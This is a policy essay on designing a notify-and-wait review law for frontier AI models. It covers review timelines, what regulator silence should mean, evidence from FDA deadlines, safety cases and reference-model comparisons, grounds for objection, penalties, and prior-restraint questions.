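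The second notice, filed once the model exists, causes a different loss. The cluster can start on other work, but the company's staff can't yet use the model, and a long review may postpone sales. Most of those sales won't be lost unless customers move to a rival. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. A 45-day wait that applied to only one company could use up much of its lead. If the rule covered all American developers, their positions relative to each other would change little, but a Chinese developer outside the rule could gain up to 45 days on them.

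### Anthropic's voluntary delays

Anthropic has already accepted two delays of its own, which give some idea of the drawbacks and benefits of waiting. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company is postponing its next pretraining run by at least six weeks and would extend that delay if necessary. Lotz also reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier", during which it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

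At the hypothetical run's rate, six weeks of idle chips would cost $403 million. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of its computing power, if any, was idle. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. If so, the delay cost little because, as with early filing, the wait overlapped with work the company was going to do anyway.

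The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much slower pace, modelled how long each measure would delay major advances. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives these median estimates.

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous abilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait before research use, for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
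| 60- to 90-day wait of the same kind | About 2 months later and 3.5–5 months later |

The training delay has so little effect in the model because research continues during it. The wait before research use applies to each new model, so the delays add up. Lifland thinks the 2–3 days are a slight underestimate. The estimates for the longer wait have very wide ranges and generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

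Amodei proposed the 60 to 90 days as a starting point for legislation, with an agency able to lengthen the wait substantially. A wait that long makes sense if the aim is to slow AI research, but a review needs only enough time to reach a sound decision. A drafter who wants both should write the slowdown as a separate rule, or companies will reasonably ask why a review that needs 45 days takes 90.

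A legal rule would at least be the same for everyone. When Anthropic earlier made temporary changes to its pace, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Adler also wanted companies to use the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place, which a waiting period alone doesn't guarantee.

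### A short screen and a longer second stage

Merger agencies screen deals briefly and make a second request for the few that need more study. The same approach would suit AI models, because many new versions are modest improvements on models that testers already know. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement after a two-week evaluation, which it could do quickly because it had studied GPT-5 closely a few months before. A regulator would have no earlier study to draw on for a new developer's first model, so that model should go straight to a full review.

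If each of the 24 notices gets a 14-day screen and one in four then gets 45 more days, the regulator needs 606 team-days a year (24 × 14 plus 6 × 45), instead of the 1,080 needed to give every notice 45 days. Three teams would then be busy about 55% of the time. If half the notices got the extra 45 days, that would rise to 80%, so the savings depend on how many notices the regulator clears at the first screen.

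In the hypothetical timetable, the company files its fuller notice on 8 July. The screen ends on 22 July, and staff can start using the model that day if the regulator has no concerns. Otherwise, the second stage lasts until 5 September, two days before the planned release. The release then stays on schedule, but the company loses almost two months of internal use.

### Starting, stopping and extending the clock

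Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly during a 20-business-day evaluation, so the version testers see may differ from the one the company releases. METR (2026), for example, evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, making its observations by 23 September and publishing them on 9 November. A company could exploit this gap by filing a weak early version to start the review period, then releasing a much stronger one when the period ended.

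annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a precise starting point. The company would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights, and could not use that version internally, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of days later. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90 as models developed problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many copies work together. Any change to the weights produces a different hash, so the company couldn't swap in another version unnoticed.

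Applied strictly, this rule would make a company wait again after fixing a safety fault that reviewers had found. The regulator could instead let the original waiting period continue if a quick retest showed no new abilities. annawang would also let the auditor release one named version early to deal with a specific emergency, such as a harmful model that the new version could counter.

Each way of managing the clock gives both sides something to exploit.

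| Rule | How the regulator might misuse it | How a company might misuse it | A useful limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short screen, longer second stage | Send every model to the second stage to avoid blame | Describe a major advance as a routine update | Published criteria, with an automatic second stage for large jumps in test scores |
| Extension | Extend every review | Offer extra time in return for a lighter review | One extension of 15 days, with written reasons |
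| Pause for missing data | Ask a trivial question just before the deadline | File a thin notice and supply bad results only on request | One combined request by day 20, limited to items the law lists |
| Early clearance | Favour well-connected companies | Press staff for a decision before a product launch | The same published test for every company |
| Fees that pay for staff | Prolong reviews to justify a larger budget | Threaten to oppose renewal of the fee | A fixed fee, due on filing whatever the outcome |

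Pauses need the tightest limits because they add so much time to the FDA's device reviews. After a pause, the clock should resume from where it stopped. Reviewers should be able to ask a further question only if it arises from the company's answer or from a test result they could not have had earlier. The regulator should also publish the total calendar time its reviews take, including pauses, as the FDA does.

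A limit on extensions won't achieve much if companies feel obliged to volunteer more time. An AI developer facing a likely objection would have the same reason to offer it as merging companies have to sign timing agreements. The law could allow such agreements but require the regulator to publish their number and length, so that Congress could see whether the 45-day limit still held in practice.

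Fees of about $1 million per notice would be trivial for a company spending $960 million on a training run, though possibly not for a smaller developer. A fee that rises with the computing power used would solve this, but it would also make the regulator's income depend on a few very large companies. Congress could reduce that dependence by paying for a minimum number of teams from general taxation and using fees only for extra capacity.

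Companies can plan for these rules only if the rules are public. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. For a compulsory rule, the statute itself should state when the review period starts, the maximum extension and the permitted reasons for a pause.

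## Deciding what silence means

Some reviews will be unfinished when the review period ends, even if its length was set carefully. US federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines, according to Mastrodimos (2023). The law therefore has to specify what a developer may do if the period ends without a decision. The best default probably depends on whether the developer's next step can be undone.

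### Four possible defaults

Suppose the 45-day window for the hypothetical company's model ends on a Friday and the testers need ten more days. The law could let the company go ahead on Saturday or make it keep waiting. It could also let the company go ahead under standard conditions, such as offering the model only as a service to a limited number of customers. Or it could automatically send the case to a higher official or a court.

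Each default gives the regulator and the developer different reasons to misbehave.

| Default | What the regulator might do | What the developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Object on the last day just to gain time, or let a hard case lapse so that nobody has to sign a decision | File a vague or enormous notice and answer questions slowly |
| Stop | Delay a model it dislikes without giving reasons, or approve one hastily under pressure | File a complete notice, then lobby for a quick yes |
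| Go under standard conditions | Leave the conditions in place and never finish the review | Settle for the conditions if they are mild, and stop cooperating |
| Referral | Pass on every difficult case | Save its best arguments for the higher official |

The main weakness of treating silence as permission to proceed is that the regulator can make protective objections, which only gain time. If it can object because information is missing, it can nearly always find something missing, and the default in practice becomes stopping rather than proceeding. A drafter could make such an objection lapse after 15 days unless the regulator adds a substantive reason.

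Letting silence mean stop also has a weakness, which is that a regulator can block a company by deliberately delaying. A refusal needs reasons that a court can examine, but a regulator that never decides gives the company nothing to dispute. Referring an overdue case to a higher official helps because it puts a named person in charge. But that official may also fail to decide, so a referral rule still needs a final default.

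The third option resembles what American lawyers call a "hammer", a statutory rule that takes effect automatically if an agency has not acted by a set date. *Statutory Hammers* (Lipton, 2026) compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. For mortgages, Congress wrote strict lending standards that would apply after 18 months unless a new consumer agency issued its own rules. Lenders supplied a lot of data, the agency adjusted its limits on fees for small loans, and nobody sued. For debit cards, Congress required fees to be "reasonable and proportional" to costs but let the Federal Reserve set the amount. The Fed proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction, then settled on 21 cents plus 0.05% of the transaction's value. Merchants sued and lost, then sued again years later in another court, which struck the rule down in 2025. That case is on appeal.

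Two cases chosen by a supporter of hammers are weak evidence, and both concern general rules rather than decisions about single products. But the reasoning also applies to AI, because a developer that can sell its model only under burdensome conditions has a reason to help the reviewers finish. Conditions written into the statute would still apply if a court threw out the agency's own rules, as one did with the longer merger form in February 2026.

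### Deemed grants for phone masts and services

American law already treats silence as consent for some mobile-phone equipment. A 2012 federal statute requires local governments to approve changes to an existing tower or base station that don't substantially alter its size. Rules from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) give them 60 days to decide, after which an unanswered request is "deemed granted". The grant takes effect only when the company tells the local government in writing that the time has run out. Officials then have a dated document and can go to court if they think the project never qualified.

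The FCC took a different approach when it set deadlines for new small antennas in 2018. A local government that missed a deadline was presumed to have broken the law, but the company still had to sue for permission. Automatic consent covered only modest changes to structures that officials had already reviewed, while a new structure needed a decision from the local government or a court. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could release a routine update to a model the regulator had already studied if the regulator didn't respond in time, but a new developer's first model would need a decision.

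The EU's Services Directive goes further by making tacit authorisation the normal rule. When an authority acknowledges an application, it must state the deadline and, where applicable, that silence will count as approval. The public-interest exception can cover public security, public health or the legitimate interests of third parties. The most dangerous AI models would easily fit that exception. Both systems show that a legislature can treat silence as consent in ordinary cases and exclude those where a mistake would hurt other people.

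### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation can help a drafter choose between go and stop. Let q be the chance that the unreviewed model or training run is dangerous, and H the harm it would then cause. Let e be the chance that finishing the review would prevent that harm, and D the cost of the further delay. Stopping prevents an average harm of q × e × H and costs D, so silence should mean stop when

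q × e × H > D.

The break-even value of q is therefore D / (e × H). If the hypothetical company's whole cluster would stand idle for another 30 days, D is $288 million.

| Harm if the model is dangerous | Break-even q if the review would certainly prevent it (e = 1) | Break-even q if the review has an even chance (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 29% | 58% |
| $10 billion | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| $100 billion | 0.29% | 0.58% |

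If the potential harm were $1 billion, stopping the model would make sense only if the regulator thought it quite likely to be dangerous. If the harm were $100 billion, a chance of about one in 350 would be enough.

These figures assume an expensive delay. If the testers need only ten more days, D falls to $96 million and every percentage in the table falls by two-thirds. If the regulator has a backlog like the EPA's and needs another 180 days, leaving the chips idle would cost $1.7 billion, though the company would surely find other work for them long before then. Stopping by default is much easier to defend if the regulator is usually only a few days late.

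### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody can measure q well. Carpenter and Ezell describe the dangers of frontier AI as "Knightian uncertainty", in which people can't attach reliable probabilities to outcomes. Drug reviewers know most of the ways a medicine can do harm, such as damaging the liver, and have statistics for estimating the risk. AI reviewers have far less of this knowledge and data. Suppose that experts' estimates of q range from 0.1% to 1%. The answer in the table is then "go" for harms of $1 billion or $10 billion. There is no answer for $100 billion, because the break-even point of 0.29% lies inside the experts' range. More arithmetic won't settle the question, so a legislature that takes harms of that size seriously has to decide who should bear the uncertainty.

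The regulator's lateness is evidence about the model. Imagine 1,000 notices, of which 20 concern dangerous models. Reviewers run late on 12 of the dangerous models, because there is more to investigate, and on 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Of the 110 late cases, 12 are dangerous, so q is about 11% for a late case, compared with 2% for all notices. With a $10 billion harm and e at 1, that difference changes the answer from go to stop. Lateness would instead suggest that a model is harmless if reviewers examined the most worrying models first and ran out of time only for the least worrying. Screening every notice early therefore makes it safer to let silence mean go.

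Irreversible steps raise e, because e should count only the harm that the regulator could prevent by acting now but not by acting later. If the company offers a model as a service and the regulator can shut it down, finishing the review first might prevent only a fifth of the harm. For a $10 billion harm, the break-even q is then 14%. If the company plans to publish the weights, a later order would prevent almost none of the harm, so e is close to 1 and the break-even q is about 3%. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug regulator can remove a medicine from the market, which makes its approval reversible in practice.

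The formula also treats all losses alike, regardless of who suffers them. The company bears most of D and can reduce it by filing early, while most of H may fall on strangers who had no say in the release. A developer worth $5 billion could not compensate the victims of a $100 billion disaster, so the fear of being sued would not make it careful enough. This is a good reason to choose stop when the two sides of the calculation are close and the possible harm is very large.

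Delay can hurt outsiders too. Wu (2025) quotes a 1980 opinion in which an appeals court said that slow proceedings can deprive firms, competitors or the public of "rights and economic opportunities". If a month's wait cost users another $700 million because a useful model reached hospitals or laboratories later, D would rise to about $1 billion. The break-even q for a $100 billion harm would then be 1%, and for a $1 billion harm, silence should never mean stop. Most benefits would still arrive later, though, so D should include only what users lose by waiting.

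### Do deadlines cause rushed approvals?

The calculation treats the quality of the regulator's work as fixed, but a deadline may change it. The best evidence comes from American drug reviews. Since 1992, the FDA has collected fees for reviewing new drugs in return for working to deadlines, an arrangement like the one for devices. A drug isn't approved just because reviewers miss the deadline, so silence still means stop. But the agency could lose fee income if it missed its targets too often.

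A March 2008 study by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs approved shortly before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times. About 14% of the near-deadline drugs later had serious safety problems, against 3% of the others. The FDA could not reproduce these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter accepted that the team had missed four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label, but said the FDA's records also had errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others.

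The correction cut the difference from almost fivefold to threefold. The percentages rest on few cases, roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a handful of missing warnings changed them a lot. An FDA official said that the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the deadline, but the corrected study put only 28% of them in that group.

A larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), first used 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month of a review. For priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen to about a twelfth of its sixth-month level. Before the deadlines existed, there was no such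 peak in the sixth month. When Congress shortened the deadline for standard drugs from 12 months to ten in 1997, the peak in their approvals moved to the tenth month. This is strong evidence that deadlines affect the timing of FDA decisions.

The researchers then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the year, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The second estimate is very imprecise because withdrawals are rare, and its standard error implies a 95% range from about 1.5 to 32. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that staff rushed the warning labels and consulted outside advisers less, but they did not test that explanation directly. They also accepted that faster access to medicines might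 have made the deadlines worthwhile.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, disputed the safety finding. After correcting what they called clear errors in the data and adding variables they thought the study had wrongly omitted, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had a stake in the answer, but the criticism is specific enough to take seriously. However, there were so few withdrawals that a real effect could fail to reach significance. The fair reading is that deadlines bunch decisions together and may make some of them worse.

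Regulators rush even where the law sets no date. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia made 18.6% of their drug approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reported side effects, including deaths, even after the researchers adjusted for the type of disease and other differences. They found no sign that companies timed their applications to reach reviewers in December. Among other remedies, they suggest a "holding tank", in which some drugs from a busy period get a second look before final approval.

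If developers had to wait for an AI regulator's approval, and Congress judged the regulator on punctuality, it would face much the same pressure as the FDA. It wouldn't need to rush out an approval if silence let the developer proceed, because doing nothing would have the same effect, but a model could then go ahead without anyone having read the notice properly. None of these studies compares the two defaults, so they can't show whether rushed approvals or poorly read notices are more common. They do support publishing how many decisions fall in the last few days of the review period, and retesting a sample of those models.

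Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in administrative law*, found that deadlines speed up American agencies only modestly. Agencies with deadlines were more likely to issue rules before hearing public comments, and deadlines tend to draw staff away from work without them.

### Can anyone challenge silence in court?

If silence means stop, a company can ask a court to order a decision. American law lets federal courts compel agency action that is "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that an agency must act within a reasonable time where Congress has set no date. Open Casebook, an online law text, describes suits over unreasonable delay as very hard to win unless a statute sets a specific deadline. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance*, the Supreme Court limited such orders to discrete actions. A decision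 on one named model by a fixed date should qualify.

Even a firm deadline doesn't guarantee that a court will quickly order the regulator to act. Sylvester (2024) describes a split between the lower courts and favours the strict approach of the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, which enforces deadlines as written. The appeals court in Washington weighs several factors, including the agency's other work. In 1991 it agreed that the FDA was missing a 180-day deadline for Barr Laboratories, a generic-drug maker, but refused to intervene because an order would only have moved Barr ahead of other companies in the queue. A court could refuse to help an AI developer for the same reason if the regulator had too few staff. Even if the developer won, the court would normally order the regulator to make a decision, not to approve the model, and that decision might come after the company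 had replaced the model.

Sylvester prefers court enforcement to hammers, but Lipton favors hammers, partly to keep disputes out of court. Lipton's approach seems better for frontier models because a standard set of conditions can apply the day after the deadline, while even a fast lawsuit takes weeks.

If a regulator's silence lets a developer go ahead, the people who might sue are rivals, neighbours or safety groups, and they have no decision to challenge, as under the 1976 chemicals law. The same problem has arisen with electricity prices. American power companies must generally give the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission 60 days' notice of a new rate, which takes effect unless the commission acts. In 2014 the commissioners split two to two over the results of a New England power auction, so the prices took effect by law. Two years later an appeals court held that it could not review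 the prices because the commission had issued no order.

Congress fixed this in 2018 by treating the commission's inaction as an order accepting a rate when a tied vote or the lack of a quorum lets the rate take effect. Each commissioner must also write a statement of their views. An AI statute could borrow both parts. The regulator would publish a short note saying that the review period had ended, which tests it had finished and why it had not objected. Outsiders would then have a decision to challenge in court. But a lawsuit could leave a developer's right to proceed in doubt for months, so the law should set a short time limit for suing and let the developer proceed in the meantime unless a judge orders otherwise.

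### Different defaults for training and release

The two-notice scheme allows a different default at each stage. The table assumes that further delay costs $100 million and that a dangerous model would cause $10 billion in harm. The values of e are guesses, chosen to show how much the answer depends on whether the regulator can still act later.

| Next step | Value of e | Break-even q | Suggested default |
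|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | 0.1, because the regulator can still halt the run | 10% | Go |
| Internal use | 0.3, because a model could do damage before outsiders notice | 3.3% | Go under standard conditions |
| Release as a service | 0.2, because the company can withdraw it | 5% | Go under standard conditions |
| Publishing the weights | 0.9, because nobody can recall them | 1.1% | Stop |

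The main objection to letting training begin if the regulator stays silent is that someone could steal the weights during the run. But a model is of little use to a thief in the first days of training, so the regulator could finish checking the company's security while training continued, provided the law let it pause the run until the company had fixed any serious weakness.

For internal use, the standard conditions could keep the model on isolated computers and bar the company from using it to build its successor. For a service, they could require the company to check customers' identities, report serious incidents within a day and withdraw the model within hours of an order. The conditions need to be strict enough that the company still wants a full decision. If they only required what it already planned to do, it would have little reason to help the reviewers finish.

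Treating silence as a refusal burdens a company less when it wants to publish weights than when it wants to take the other steps, because it can usually sell the model as a service while it waits. To prevent an endless delay, the law could require overdue cases to go to the head of the agency, who would have 15 days to decide and give reasons. After that, the company could ask a court for an order, but it still could not publish the weights without approval.

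Legislators who find four defaults too complicated could get most of the same result with one. If the regulator stayed silent, the company could take the next step under standard conditions, including a ban on publishing the weights.

A notify-and-wait law would still need a rule for government shutdowns. The one that began in October 2025 lasted 43 days, nearly all of a 45-day review period. If the clock kept running, a developer could gain the right to proceed while reviewers were furloughed, as some companies selling shares did that autumn. Pausing the clock would instead delay developers because of a budget dispute they did not cause. A fair compromise would be to let the clock run for training and for services under standard conditions, and to pause it for everything else.

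## What the notice must show and what an objection must show

The default outcome matters only when the regulator hasn't decided in time. Otherwise, the result depends on what evidence the developer had to submit and what officials must establish before they can object. Legislators need to set these two standards together. If a notice can contain little evidence and an objection requires proof of harm, the developer has an incentive not to look for danger.

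### Three standards of evidence

Legislators could require a developer to submit only the test data it already has, as the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 does for chemical makers. This rule is cheap to follow and leaves little to dispute, but it rewards companies for not testing, and most chemical notices under the Act contained no test data. A frontier developer would have more to submit because it tests its models for commercial reasons, but few customers will pay for a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

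A second option, similar to the 510(k), is for the developer to name a model that the regulator has already reviewed and show that the new one is no more dangerous.

The most demanding option is a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a report in which a developer argues from evidence that a system poses no unacceptable risk in a particular setting. The report has an objective, an argument that the system meets the objective, evidence for each step, and a scope within which the argument holds. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

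Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people below one in 10 million a year. The developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried, citing tests that show it stays below "red lines", or dangerous levels of ability. The scope includes a buffer for a year of better prompting and software, and for some further training. Once improvements use up the buffer, the developer must write a new case.

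The table applies each standard to the hypothetical company, which starts training on 1 March and plans to release its model on 7 September.

| Standard | Short notice, before training | Full notice, before anyone outside the testing team uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over what you have | Dates, planned compute, and any existing forecasts and security plans | All existing test results, good or bad, and a record of problems during training |
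| Comparison with an earlier model | The earlier model's name, the changes in compute, data and training method, and forecast scores | Results of the same tests on both models, with equal tools and computing time, and a list of new abilities, tools and types of customer |
| Safety case | The objective, the red lines, the security plan, and the points at which the company will stop training to test the model | The finished argument, all results for and against it, outside testers' reports, tests of the safeguards, and the conditions under which the argument would fail |

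Belfield suggests further items that would suit the short notice under any of these standards. The company could state whether the training data include biological sequences, how it has protected the data from tampering, and who owns the computing cluster and where it is. It could also explain how staff will monitor the run for unexpected abilities. That plan matters as much as the forecast, because a model can develop abilities that nobody predicted.

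### Comparing general-purpose models

The device test begins with intended use, which is clear for a thermometer. But a developer could say that its model is for "answering questions and carrying out tasks on a computer", and every new model would then have the same intended use as the last. If the regulator required a detailed list of uses instead, almost no new model would match an earlier one.

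It makes more sense to compare the ways in which two models could cause serious harm. The EU's code of practice already does this, one danger at a time. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur.
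- The model scores no higher than the reference model on quick, up-to-date tests, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

Similar designs and similar amounts of compute aren't enough to meet these conditions, because reinforcement learning can add abilities that neither would reveal. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to o1-mini, a much smaller version of OpenAI's o1 that still outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. A regulator that compared only size and compute might have let it through without close review, so the short comparison should not be available for models trained with a new method.

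A small improvement can also let a model do something it usually failed at before. Suppose a dangerous task has 20 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in 12% of attempts (0.9^20). At 95% per step it succeeds in 36% of attempts, and at 98% in 67%. A test of single steps would show a difference of only eight percentage points between the weakest and strongest of these models, so the comparison should include whole tasks.

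Small differences could also accumulate, as they can with medical devices. If each model were allowed to score two points higher than the last on a biology test, a company that released seven models a year could gain 14 points without a full review. The EU code largely prevents this, because a reference model must normally have completed the full risk assessment. On a natural reading, a model that used the shortcut can't become the reference for the next one. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

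The code lets models that were on the market before its publication in July 2025 serve as references without a full assessment, much as devices sold before 1976 could serve as predicates. This exception should matter less over time, because few new frontier models will score as low as those older ones.

Comparison is most useful when a company releases several related models together. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of training Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models at once. If the developer shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and puts similar safeguards on the other two, it has little more to do for them. With the review times suggested earlier, one 45-day review and two 14-day screens would take 73 team-days, compared with 135 for three full reviews. Reviewers could concentrate on what was new and wouldn't have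 to decide each time how much risk is acceptable.

But comparing a new model to a reference model can't show that the reference model was safe enough. It also helps little when the new model is more capable than any before it, and such models most need review.

### Safety cases and "paper safety"

A developer can write a safety case for an unprecedented model because the case doesn't depend on a predecessor. The developer must explain why its tests are relevant, but is free to choose methods that suit the model.

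The objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is for an event to happen less than once in 10 million years. Establishing this directly, with 95% confidence, would require observing about 30 million years without one. The developer therefore has to rely on an argument, which depends on whether the developer has drawn the red lines in the right places and measured the model properly. Test results can understate a model's abilities, so the case also needs a margin for error.

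Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but not much of the practice behind it. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when development begins and update it until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly explain why tests found nothing alarming after a model has already been built. Feakins et al. argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of careful engineering decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document only confirms a decision the company has already made.

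This is a good argument for requiring a first version of the case before training. In July, officials could check whether the company had stopped to test the model when it said it would, and whether it had moved any red lines since January. But the comparison with aircraft is limited, because engineers can calculate how a thicker wing will behave, while AI developers can't yet calculate which abilities a training method will produce. Buhl and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. For some future models, an honest developer may be unable to write a convincing case, and a strict rule would then keep the model off the market until the science improved.

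There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective. A company with good writers could build a persuasive safety case on weak tests. The EU code offers some protection against this. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's web version, requires developers to justify why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see what the model did as well as its score.

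A workable law could combine the three standards. Every notice would include all the developer's relevant results. Comparison would be enough for smaller versions of a reviewed model and for routine updates. The developer would need a safety case for its first frontier model, a new training method, and any model that scored higher on a dangerous ability than those already reviewed.

### Grounds for objection

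In late August, reviewers find that the hypothetical company's model is as good as an expert at working out why a virus experiment failed. The company has never tested whether this help would let a beginner complete such an experiment. Whether the regulator can object depends on the ground for objection set out in the statute.

| Ground | What the regulator must show | Can it object to this model? |
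|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Some reason for concern | Yes |
| Insufficient information | A gap in the evidence about a serious danger | Yes, until the company fills the gap |
| Likely serious harm | That the release would probably cause serious harm | Probably not |
| Imminent catastrophe | That a disaster is happening or about to happen | No |

Suspicion is too weak a ground for an objection, because a regulator could use it to block a company it disliked and a court would have little to examine. Imminent catastrophe, the test for orders under the FRONTIER Act, suits an emergency power, but in a routine review it would let nearly every model through. Likely serious harm falls between the two, but officials would have to predict what criminals would do with a model that nobody outside the company had used.

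A review can end with evidence that the model is acceptably safe, evidence that it is dangerous, or too little evidence to tell. The third outcome will be common at the frontier. If the regulator can object on the ground of insufficient information, the developer bears the burden of proof. Otherwise the regulator bears it, and a developer can benefit from leaving a test undone. The ground needs careful wording. The 1976 chemicals law mentioned insufficient information but still left the burden on the EPA, which also had to show possible risk or substantial exposure.

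As the food-packaging rules show, a law can put this burden on the developer and still treat the regulator's silence as consent.

Officials can always think of another test, so objections based on missing evidence need limits. Such an objection should name the danger, the missing evidence and a practical way to supply it. If the developer provides the evidence and it shows no serious problem, the objection should end. If no suitable test exists, the regulator should have to consider a restricted release before blocking the model altogether.

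The FDA's rules for clinical trials require the agency to show more for some objections than for others. Missing safety information is enough to stop a trial, but the agency can object to a later-stage trial's design only if the design is "clearly deficient". The FDA explained that this wording "intentionally places a substantial burden on FDA", so that it won't stop trials over trivial or easily corrected flaws. Rules for frontier AI could likewise let a regulator object because evidence about biological weapons is missing, but require it to show much more to reject a developer's choice of testing method.

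The statute also has to define acceptable risk. According to the Office of Lori Trahan, outside assessors under the FRONTIER Act would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test could allow a very useful model to impose a large risk on people who never use it. A fixed probability limit, as in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, is stricter but almost impossible to verify. A more practical rule would list the dangerous abilities that require safeguards and let the regulator object if the safeguards are absent or fail in testing.

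Before training, the regulator should be able to object only if the notice is incomplete, the forecast is inconsistent with the planned compute and data, or security falls below a stated level.

### Conditions, pauses and bans

An objection can lead to conditions on a release or a delay instead of a ban. In the virus example, the company could release the model with a filter that blocked detailed virology help for unverified customers. If the two sides couldn't agree on a filter, the regulator could pause the release until the company had run the missing test. A ban would make sense only if no available safeguard reduced the danger enough.

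Existing laws already use graduated remedies in this way. Under the U.S. Code, an EPA order may restrict a poorly understood chemical only "to the extent necessary" to protect against unreasonable risk. According to the eCFR, the FDA generally tries informal talks or a clinical hold before moving to terminate a clinical trial application, and it must normally let the company respond before termination.

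A pause can become a ban if nobody ends it. NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) notes that a trial application may become inactive if a hold lasts more than a year. By then an AI developer would probably have replaced its model. A pause should therefore expire after perhaps 60 days unless the regulator extends it and gives reasons. The regulator should also state in each order what the company must do to have it lifted. The FRONTIER Act would require this, and would require the Secretary of Commerce to rescind an order once the company had met the conditions.

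Appeals need to be fast for the same reason. The company could have ten days to appeal to a senior official who took no part in the review, and the official could have 15 days to decide. The company could then go to a federal court, which would have a deadline to rule. If the appeal is about publishing weights, the objection should remain in force until the appeal ends, since a later ruling for the regulator couldn't undo the release. If it is about a service, the company could operate under the regulator's proposed conditions during the appeal.

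Penalties for starting early have to exceed what the company gains. Suppose a company expects $40 million a day from its new model and releases it 30 days early, gaining $1.2 billion. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $10 million a day for violating an order would come to $300 million for a single continuing violation. If the company had only an even chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $2.4 billion to remove the incentive. The statute could set the fine as a multiple of the company's gain and add criminal liability for executives who knowingly break the rule, as the FRONTIER Act does for wilful violations. If a training run began without notice, the regulator could also take away most of the benefit of starting early by barring the company from using the resulting model until it had passed a full review.

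### Free speech and prior restraint

An American developer that received an objection would probably argue that the objection violated the First Amendment. A government order that forbids speech in advance is a "prior restraint", and courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

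The First Amendment argument is strongest for publishing weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of another appeals court ruled that a licensing rule for exporting encryption code was an unlawful prior restraint, but the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Developers could add that researchers study and modify published weights, and that users have a right to receive the information a model provides.

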